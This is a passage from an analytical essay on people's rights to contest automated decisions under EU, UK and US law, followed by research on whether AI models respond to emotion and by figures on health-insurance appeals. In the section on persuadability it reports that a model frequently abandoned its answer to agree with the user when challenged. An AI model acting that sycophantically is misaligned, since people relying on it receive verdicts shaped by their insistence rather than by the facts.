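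A company that claims trade secrecy must still hand the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law may not rule out access to trade secrets in advance. Under this approach, a judge could have examined the weights used to calculate Glenn Rodriguez's COMPAS score.

The Court tied this right to Article 22 because people need to understand a decision to contest it effectively. They don't need an explanation before they can contest a decision, but without one Holm could hardly discover that the software had used only her January income.

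### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits. Article 86 applies when such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

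Article 86 covers some cases that Article 22 misses, because it also applies to decisions that are not solely automated. If a loan officer refuses Holm after considering a high-risk system's score, Article 86 would still entitle her to an explanation. But it does not entitle her to contest the refusal or have anyone review it. Where other EU law already provides an explanation, as the GDPR does after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Article 86 adds nothing.

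Most duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the amendment as in force from 27 July.

The delay makes it unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed postponing only parts of the high-risk chapter. An applicant could therefore argue that she has been able to demand an explanation since August 2026. But the parts to be postponed include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could reply that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply. The duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them is also in the high-risk chapter,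 so for now many of them would not know to ask for an explanation.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have weakened the requirement that automation be "necessary" under the contract exception, so that a company could have automated a decision even if a person could have made it equally well.

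*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute tested the proposal on four past disputes over workplace data. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence in the case of the deactivated drivers. It could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers, and the availability of human investigators would no longer have counted against it. The institute works for trade unions, so it has a side in this debate, but the argument follows directly from the proposed wording.

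The proposal met resistance in the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed a compromise draft from February in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the version in the second compromise was practically identical to the existing law. Their similar readings of the drafts are more credible because the two groups wanted opposite things.

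Part of the Commission's idea may remain in the preamble. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it appears to keep a sentence allowing companies to automate decisions that a human could make. A preamble cannot override an article, but courts use it to interpret words such as "necessary".

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists the changes that position would make to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. In the European Parliament, a draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the Parliament adopts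 its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore remains as the EU adopted it in 2016.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

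Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it, and for low customer ratings. The authority found that drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

The authority found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had not properly informed drivers that a computer was making them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next", Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

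Uber disputes much of this. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers whom the system suspended temporarily. Uber has appealed, according to a November note by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

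Uber's point about disputes shows how Article 22 differs from a right to appeal. If none of the three exceptions applies, the automated decision is unlawful from the start, and a later appeal does not make it lawful. This helps a driver who has rent to pay, because even a fair appeal that restores her account after three weeks leaves her without three weeks' income.

The case also shows the limits of leaving enforcement to regulators. The drivers complained in 2020, the decision came six years later, and an appeal is still to follow. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, and Mills & Reeve put it at almost 2% of turnover for 2025. But a fine does not compensate drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

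### Britain after the 2025 act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 and reversed its default, so organisations may now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they offer safeguards. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

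According to Mills & Reeve, a British company can rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible legal basis that requires it to weigh its own interests against the person's, while an EU company needs a contract, a law or consent. Mills & Reeve add that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

Article 22C requires an organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards are close to the EU's but better for some people. Article 22C covers decisions that a statute authorises, so a person whose benefit a computer has stopped does not have to rely on safeguards in the benefits statute.

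Under the new Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations specifying when a decision does or does not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to stop companies from presenting a rubber stamp as a review. But they could also declare that a light check counts as meaningful, and the people affected would lose their right to contest.

Since June 2026 organisations have also had to have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days. A person whose complaint is not resolved can go to the ICO or to court.

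### Four approaches in three American states

The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision. Several states have passed laws that grant some of the parts.

From 1 January 2027, California's regulations bind businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses such technology on them, explain on request how it worked in their case, and let them opt out. But the state's privacy statute exempts much of the personal information that federal financial law already covers, so many bank customers will not get the full benefit of these rights.

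A California business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision. The regulations thus let the business, rather than the applicant, choose between an opt-out and an appeal, although only the appeal would require someone to consider Holm's closing statement.

As introduced, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. It follows SB 7, a similar bill that California's governor vetoed in 2025. SB 947 is closer to the EU's ban than California's regulations are, because it would require a human to be involved before a worker loses her job.

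Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024. It provided for an appeal with human review if technically feasible. The legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires human review only to the extent commercially reasonable. A court order has also limited enforcement.

The change of wording could matter a lot for small decisions. A $30 review is easy to justify on Holm's $9,000 loan. On a $300 loan to someone with the same corrected score of 0.84, the lender would expect to earn only $12, or $4 per $100 lent. It could argue that a $30 review is not commercially reasonable even if the applicant is certain to win. A court might well answer that the applicant's interest counts too, but the wording leaves room for the argument. People who borrow $300 are often those who most need the money.

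Connecticut instead amended its consumer privacy law in 2025. Since July 2026, people there have been able to question the result of an automated decision, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. If the decision concerned housing, they can also have wrong data corrected and get a new evaluation. The law therefore gives rejected tenants, but not rejected borrowers, something close to a right to contest a factual error.

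| | Notice | Explanation | Human review or contest | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes | On request | Both, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Regulators, and individuals in court |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, after the delay | On request, with the start date uncertain | Neither | Mainly regulators |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Both | ICO, and individuals in court |
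| California, from 2027 | Before use | On request | Opt-out, or appeal to a human | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado | Yes | After an adverse decision | Human review if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Yes | On request | Questions about any result; new evaluation for housing only | Attorney general |

The American laws are weakest in the last column. If a company ignores someone, she can complain to a state official, but the official has many complaints and may not pursue hers. In the EU and Britain she can sue the company herself, although few people would do this over a van loan.

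### Refusing a challenge as unreasonable

None of these laws makes an angry tone a ground for refusing a challenge, but several let an organisation refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The phrase comes from Article 12 of the GDPR, which covers requests under Article 22 as well as requests for access to data. Article 12 also lets the organisation charge a reasonable fee instead of refusing. Either way, the organisation must prove that the request fits the description. If it refuses, it must tell the person why and where she can complain.

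"Unfounded" concerns the request and "manifestly" sets a high bar. Holm's claim about the car loan is not manifestly unfounded when a closing statement could prove it, whatever else is in her letter. The ICO's guidance on access requests says that abusive language is unacceptable but does not necessarily make a request manifestly unfounded. The ICO does regard a request as manifestly unfounded if the person has no real wish to exercise her right and only wants to harass the organisation.

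"Excessive" mostly concerns repetition. In a case decided in January 2025 (C-416/23), the Austrian data protection authority had refused to deal with a man who sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. The Court of Justice held that the number of complaints alone could not justify the refusal, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention on his part. The case concerned complaints to a regulator, but Article 12 uses the same words for requests to companies. If Holm wrote three times because the lender had ignored her first two letters, the lender could hardly call the third one excessive.

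The Digital Omnibus would change the right of access more than it would change Article 22. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. It also wanted to treat overly broad requests as excessive and to lower the burden of proof on the organisation. Under existing law, people don't have to give a reason for asking. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist (C-307/22).

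The Council's version is narrower. According to Lewis Silkin, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example because someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This would mostly write the Austrian ruling into the law, but a test of intention is riskier than a test of repetition because a company has to infer intention, and a furious letter is the most readily available evidence. Holm told the lender that it ought to be ashamed, and an officer looking for an excuse could take this to mean that she wants to cause trouble. The word "solely" should protect her, since she plainly wants the loan as well.

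California and Connecticut use almost the same words as the GDPR in their privacy statutes and also put the burden of proof on the business. In Colorado, the main new ground for refusal is cost. Under federal law on credit reports, which applies in every state, a credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days if Holm disputes the car loan. The bureau may stop if it reasonably determines that the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for instance because she has given too little information to check. It then has five business days to tell her so and give its reasons.

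These grounds require an organisation to point to something about the request or the person's purpose, and "she was very emotional" is neither. But this protection covers only the rights themselves. If a loan officer genuinely made the decision herself, Article 22 does not oblige the lender to consider Holm's view that it was wrong. The lender would still have to correct a false debt under Article 16, but it could ignore the rest of Holm's letter because it was rude.

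## Whether AI systems ignore emotion, and whether that makes them impartial

The factual half of the dispassion claim is that AI systems decide without responding to emotion. Researchers can test this by giving a language model the same case twice and changing only the emotional material. The models' answers hardly change when a clear rule settles the case. Presentation can affect the result in cases that call for judgement, though much of the evidence for this concerns skilled argument or writing style, and only some concerns emotion.

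### Judges and models given the same cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower-court decision that either agreed or conflicted with precedent.

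*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had an AI model draft, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When judges took the test, their rulings varied with how sympathetic the defendant was, and precedent affected them less. GPT-4o's rulings followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character, much like those of law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

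The experiment is weak evidence of how much sympathy affects judges in general, because it used a single appeal and only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of its four versions.

In a 2026 study, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a choice-of-law problem, which asks which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, that 61 judges had already decided. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, whereas GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that this may be unfair to the judges where the law is a loose standard, because a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion the standard allows.

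### A refused mortgage with a hardship story

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, on nine invented cases about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. A rule settled each case. In one, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage and has a credit score of 672, but the lender requires at least 680. The correct decision is to refuse. Chun and Elkins gave the models three versions:

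1. The score is 672, and the applicant adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger.
2. The score is 672, and a neutral passage of about the same length describes something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.
3. The score is 700.

A model that follows the rule refuses in the first two versions and approves in the third. The neutral passage is necessary because a longer prompt could change the answer by itself. The third version shows whether the model can change its answer at all, since a model that refused everyone would also be unaffected by hardship stories.

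Across 14,618 responses to the first two kinds of version, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense stories had no greater effect. When the facts changed, the models gave the right answer at least 97% of the time in the loan and triage cases that Chun and Elkins checked, but only about half the time in two of the grade appeals.

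Chun and Elkins express the effect as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the approval rate with the emotional story and p₂ the rate without it. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%, so a rise from 1% to 6% counts as about three times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. Chun and Elkins found h = 0.003 for the models, and they cite studies of people in which h was between 0.3 and 0.8. For a decision-maker who approves 500 of 1,000 applicants without a story, these values mean:

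| h | Approvals per 1,000 with the story |
|---|---|
| 0.003 (models) | 501 or 502 |
| 0.3 (people, low end) | 648 |
| 0.8 (people, high end) | 859 |

The comparison with people is indirect, because nobody gave these nine cases to loan officers or nurses. The closest human evidence that Chun and Elkins cite is a review of 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Such evidence often bears on guilt (an illegally obtained confession, for example), so it is harder to set aside than a story with no bearing on the decision. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Nine cases are also a small sample of the decisions that lenders, hospitals and universities make, even with thousands of responses.

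The models might have ignored the stories only because the prompt told them to, but when Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the effect was still only +1.0 points. In a separate test, they deleted the rules that made hardship inadmissible and put the story among the facts of the case. The effect was +2.4 points, with an interval of −1.1 to +5.8, so a modest effect remains possible under those conditions.

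The models do process the stories. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, mentioned the story every time and rejected it as irrelevant. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive because, as Posner said in his lecture, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision.

Holm's letter is angry, unlike a hardship story, which is meant to evoke pity. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six emotions, including anger, on three models in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*. They put an emotional sentence, sometimes a mildly rude one, before questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Accuracy usually changed very little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. But these were exam questions, and none required a model to reconsider a decision about the angry person.

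### Hard cases and skilled advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and other models, in 20 set-ups, acted as judges and picked a winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

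Being open to persuasion is not necessarily a fault in a judge. A good argument may draw attention to something relevant, and a judge whom nobody can persuade isn't giving anyone a hearing. To separate legal content from rhetoric, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. These advocates beat otherwise identical ones in all eight comparisons, but by small margins. Content therefore made some difference, but eloquence may have too.

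By contrast, the order in which the two sides appear is never a good reason for a decision. Reversing it changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, and 58% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, at its lowest reasoning setting.

Suttle and Lillis also asked models to decide a case without arguments, and then gave them an argument for the opposite side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the case and the argument together in a new conversation, it changed its original answer in 11% of trials. When the argument came as a reply to that answer, it did so in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the argument came as a reply (11%) than in a new conversation (17%). If a lender used a sycophantic model to handle complaints, applicants who argued back, whatever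 their grounds, would do better than those who accepted the first answer.

### Simulated jurors and patients

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested how emotional appeals affect AI verdicts in 500 disputed criminal cases. The defendants had made statements to justify their conduct, express remorse or win sympathy. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played jurors with various backgrounds and political views, and gave verdicts with and without the statement. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model.

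The statement changed verdicts in both directions, so an emotional appeal can also hurt the person who makes it. Of the 20 models, 15 became harsher on average after the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a milder verdict 8% of the time and a harsher one 14% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a milder verdict 15% of the time and a harsher one 5% of the time. Some simulated jurors took remorse for an admission of guilt, and others distrusted a statement because it was too polished.

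Wu also found that a match between the juror's background and the defendant's mattered more than emotion or remorse. A juror played by GPT-5 Mini said that as a mother she felt "deep compassion" for a defendant who feared for her baby. But Wu had asked the models to play these people, so a model that imitated a partial juror was following the prompt, and it may decide differently when it isn't playing a part. The statements also contained explanations and admissions, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the emotion changed it. Some verdicts may have changed by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

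In medicine, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with four older models: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med. The researchers edited written cases to change the patient's gender or to make the patient sound hesitant ("maybe", "sort of") or expressive ("wow", "really"), while trying to keep the medical content the same. The students and models then judged whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, or needed tests or other resources. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'.

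This conclusion depends on a measure called mutual information, which shows how well the answers to one version of the cases predict the answers to another. Its maximum is higher when the answers are more varied. If a model and a student both give every patient the same answer in both versions, a model that recommends home care to 2% of patients scores 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it to 40% scores 0.97 bits. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so their low scores may partly reflect how uniform their answers were. The study is a reason to check medical models for sensitivity to gender and style, but it is weak evidence that they are more sensitive than people.

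The students were more sensitive than the models to AI-written summaries. They made over 30% more recommendations of home care when they read a summary of a case instead of the original. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the AI-written text may have left out or played down symptoms. Similarly, a loan officer who reads only a model's summary of Holm's letter may not learn about the car loan, because the summary may leave it out along with the insults.

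### Clear rules, open questions and relevant facts

These results differ partly because some of the cases left much more room for judgement than others. A credit score of 672 is below 680 regardless of the applicant's feelings, but no such comparison settles a case that has divided a court of appeal. Chun and Elkins found a hint of this when they added three cases with vague criteria. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so this may have been chance.

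They also tested five immigration cases, where the average effect was +0.8 points, but +6.1 points for Llama-3-8B, a small older model. One case concerned an asylum claim made after the deadline, and its stories of torture and persecution had no effect on any model.

The experiments also differ in whether the emotional material contained relevant facts. Chun and Elkins wrote stories that contained nothing relevant to the decision, but they concede that real stories often contain evidence. For instance, a patient's distress may indicate how ill she is.

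Suppose the mortgage applicant writes a frightened account of leaving a violent husband, and mentions halfway through that he opened a credit card in her name and never paid it. Without that card, her score would be 695. The lender should investigate, correct the record and approve her. A model that disregards her whole account as a hardship story would refuse her, and that refusal would look like a success in a test of whether stories sway the model.

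Ignoring the emotion in a letter is therefore useful only if the system first finds the relevant facts in it. Chun and Elkins showed that models respond when a fact changes in the right field of the file, which is easier than finding that fact in a letter. In a small follow-up, they used stories that hinted at relevant evidence, and approvals changed by +0.3 points (−6.7 to +7.9). They count this as robustness, but a good loan officer would have asked the applicant about such a hint, which the models had no chance to do.

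On this evidence, a model that had the closing statement could probably check Holm's car loan without her insults affecting the answer. How it would treat her missed payments is harder to predict, because no rule sets how far a broken hip excuses them.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released stronger ones since. Newer models may be steadier. When Suttle and Lillis gave models an argument for only one side, the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were usually harder to sway than those companies' small ones. But Wu's results show no simple trend. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 22% of its verdicts after hearing the defendant, while the much older GPT-4o Mini changed 14%.

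### Equity and mercy

A model that considers only the rule and the facts the rule mentions would apply the rule even when the result is unjust. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied cases where the law and justice conflict. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice.

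Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. Posner and Saran tried similar prompts without success. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, which supports the noise argument for automation.

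*AI and the Law*, Katz's research page, describes a similar difference in experiments on contracts. When the other party to a contract was in real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

The models lack what Aristotle called equity. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes it as correcting the law where it fails because it is general. Legislators write for the usual case, so in an unusual one the judge should decide as the legislators would have if they had known about it. In the *Rhetoric*, he gives the example of a law against wounding with iron. A man who strikes someone while wearing a ring breaks the letter of that law, but it would be equitable not to convict him under it.

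Aristotle compares equity to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. This is consistent with his warning that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, because the lead rule bends only to fit what it measures.

Equity also differs from mercy. A lender is merciful if it considers Holm a bad risk but lends to her out of kindness. It is equitable if it recognises that missed payments usually predict default, but that hers came from an injury that has healed. Huq's reply that nobody can have a right to mercy isn't a reason to reject a request for equity, because the lender can check that request against evidence.

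Aristotle's definition doesn't require the judge to feel anything. Defenders of emotion in judging could answer that sympathy is how a judge notices that a case is unusual. Sympathy probably helps, but it is unreliable. The loan officer who was moved by Pruitt's letter noticed his hospital stay but overlooked the same fact in Marek's plainer letter.

Posner and Saran side with the human judges. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes a passage in which they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. In the same passage, they reason that GPT-4o decided much as students do, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. Posner asked his lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

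This argument overlooks that experienced judges could be better than students at nearly everything and still have acquired a habit of favouring defendants they like. Their departures from precedent were equitable only if the sympathetic facts were relevant to the law's purpose. If those facts merely made the defendant likeable, they biased the judges' decisions.

Chun and Elkins, who view the models more favourably, accept that ignoring emotional content may be undesirable in decisions about asylum, disability and end-of-life care. In these decisions, the official often has to assess a person's suffering.

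### Unemotional, consistent, accurate and value-neutral

A system can be unemotional without being consistent, accurate or value-neutral. Holm's lender could have any of the first three properties and still treat her wrongly:

| Property | How to test for it | How the lender could pass and still wrong Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional | Send calm and angry letters with the same facts | It refuses both because of a debt she has paid |
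| Consistent | Repeat the case and reorder the documents | It uses January's income for every gardener |
| Accurate | Compare predictions with what borrowers did | It predicts defaults well on average by counting her neighbours' debts against her |
| Value-neutral | No test, because somebody has to decide what counts | It cannot pass |

An AI system cannot be value-neutral, because people choose what it counts and where to set its threshold. Someone at the mortgage lender, for example, decided that hardship should not count, although a lender could reasonably ask whether a borrower's trouble was temporary. The models in Chun and Elkins's experiment applied these choices faithfully, but that does not show the choices were right, and it does not address an applicant's objection to the rule itself.

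Impartiality is narrower than value-neutrality, and a system can achieve it. An impartial decision-maker gives no weight to things that should not count, such as who a person is or how well she writes. Emotion is only one source of partiality. Chun and Elkins cite experiments by Germani and Spitale in which four models, without any emotional appeal, changed their evaluations of a text when the prompt attributed it to, for example, a person from China. A judge that favours whichever side is presented first is also partial without being emotional.

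Katz's proposed framework for evaluating AI in legal decisions has separate headings for accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, so a score on one can't substitute for scores on the others.

### An experiment that separates tone from facts

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary tone and relevant facts separately, and give the same cases to models and to people. They could start with several hundred real refusals that a tribunal or ombudsman later examined in full, so that the right answer is known as reliably as possible. For each case, they would write four letters: calm with a relevant fact, angry with the same fact, calm without it, and angry without it. Half the cases should depend on a clear rule and half on judgement. Current models and experienced officers would then decide them all, with no officer seeing two versions of the same case.

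The most important result would be whether a fact counts for less when an angry person supplies it. Suppose the decisions came out like this:

| | Calm letter | Angry letter |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant fact | 20% approved | 20% approved |
| Relevant fact | 70% approved | 50% approved |

The bottom row shows that anger has an effect. The relevant fact raises approvals by 50 points in a calm letter but by only 30 in an angry one, so one in five applicants with a good ground loses because of her tone. An experiment that used only irrelevant stories would produce only the top row, and researchers would wrongly conclude from it that anger has no effect.

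Researchers would need roughly 800 decisions in each of the four cells to reliably detect an effect half that size. Collecting that many would cost very little with models but a good deal with loan officers. Researchers should also add a pleading version of each letter, because a moving story may affect a system's decisions even if anger doesn't.

If tone made no difference in any row, and the models found the relevant facts at least as often as the officers did, the factual half of the claim that AI systems are dispassionate would be true for decisions of that kind. If the models ignored the anger but missed facts that the officers found, a lender that used them to read complaints would treat angry and calm applicants alike, but it would refuse more people who should have had the loan.

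## How often challenges succeed, and how many are never made

Whether an organisation can safely dismiss angry letters depends partly on how often their writers are right. American health insurance has the best figures, because the government makes insurers report how many requests they refuse and how many refusals they reverse. In the largest programme with several years of data, patients who appeal usually win, but about nine in ten denials go unappealed.

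### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7%, according to the health policy research group KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000, and 80.7% of those, or about 380,000, were overturned. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

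In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). That figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily show a fall from the earlier rate. The same brief gives 47% for Medicaid plans run by private insurers, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% for plans bought on the federal marketplace. Individual insurers differ even more. In the 2024 data, Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed Medicare Advantage denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

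The inspector general of the US health department looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Investigators collected the decisions that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers made in June 2024. The insurers had refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover from an illness or operation, and they reversed 95% of those refusals on appeal, as HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) shows. The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found much lower overturn rates for two more expensive kinds of hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds how many people appealed. Multiplying the two rates gives the last column here:

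| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Insurers reversed similar shares of all their nursing facility and long-term hospital denials, although the overturn rate on appeal was much higher for nursing facilities. The higher rate therefore may not mean that insurers are worse at judging nursing facility requests. Perhaps only patients with the strongest cases appeal when an insurer refuses a nursing facility, while people refused a long-term hospital appeal even with weak cases. Or the nursing facility denials may be worse, including the 82% that nobody appealed. The inspector general took this second possibility seriously and said that the 95% overturn rate raised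 concerns about the denials that people had not appealed.

Winning a challenge also takes time. The initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average, and many patients spent those days in a hospital bed they were partly paying for.

### Why an insurer reverses itself

An overturned denial is not always a mistake by the person or program that made it. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, similarly objected that the inspector general's reports ignored missing documentation and other administrative reasons for denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This is a reasonable defence of the reviewer, who could only judge the file she had. It is a weaker defence of the insurer, which could have asked for the missing document before refusing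 care that the patient needed.

Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to reverse the denials people do appeal than to defend them. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic review, which may partly explain their lower overturn rates. So an overturn rate of 80% probably reflects a mix of bad first decisions, incomplete files and insurers' wish to avoid independent review.

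None of the national figures separates denials that involved AI from those that did not. They are evidence of how challenges to large organisations turn out, and decisions involving AI could be overturned more or less often. Supporters of appeals can conclude at most that hundreds of thousands of people a year object to a refusal and get it changed, so a disappointed patient's objection is far from worthless.

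People who appeal are not typical, so their results do not show how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. Counting every reversal as an error, about 9% of all denials were wrong if every unappealed denial was right, and about 98% if every one was wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but appeal statistics alone cannot narrow the range.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary and one of the contractors in the inspector general's report, has become the centre of an argument about AI. It handled half of the requests for nursing facilities and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. NaviHealth owns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients.

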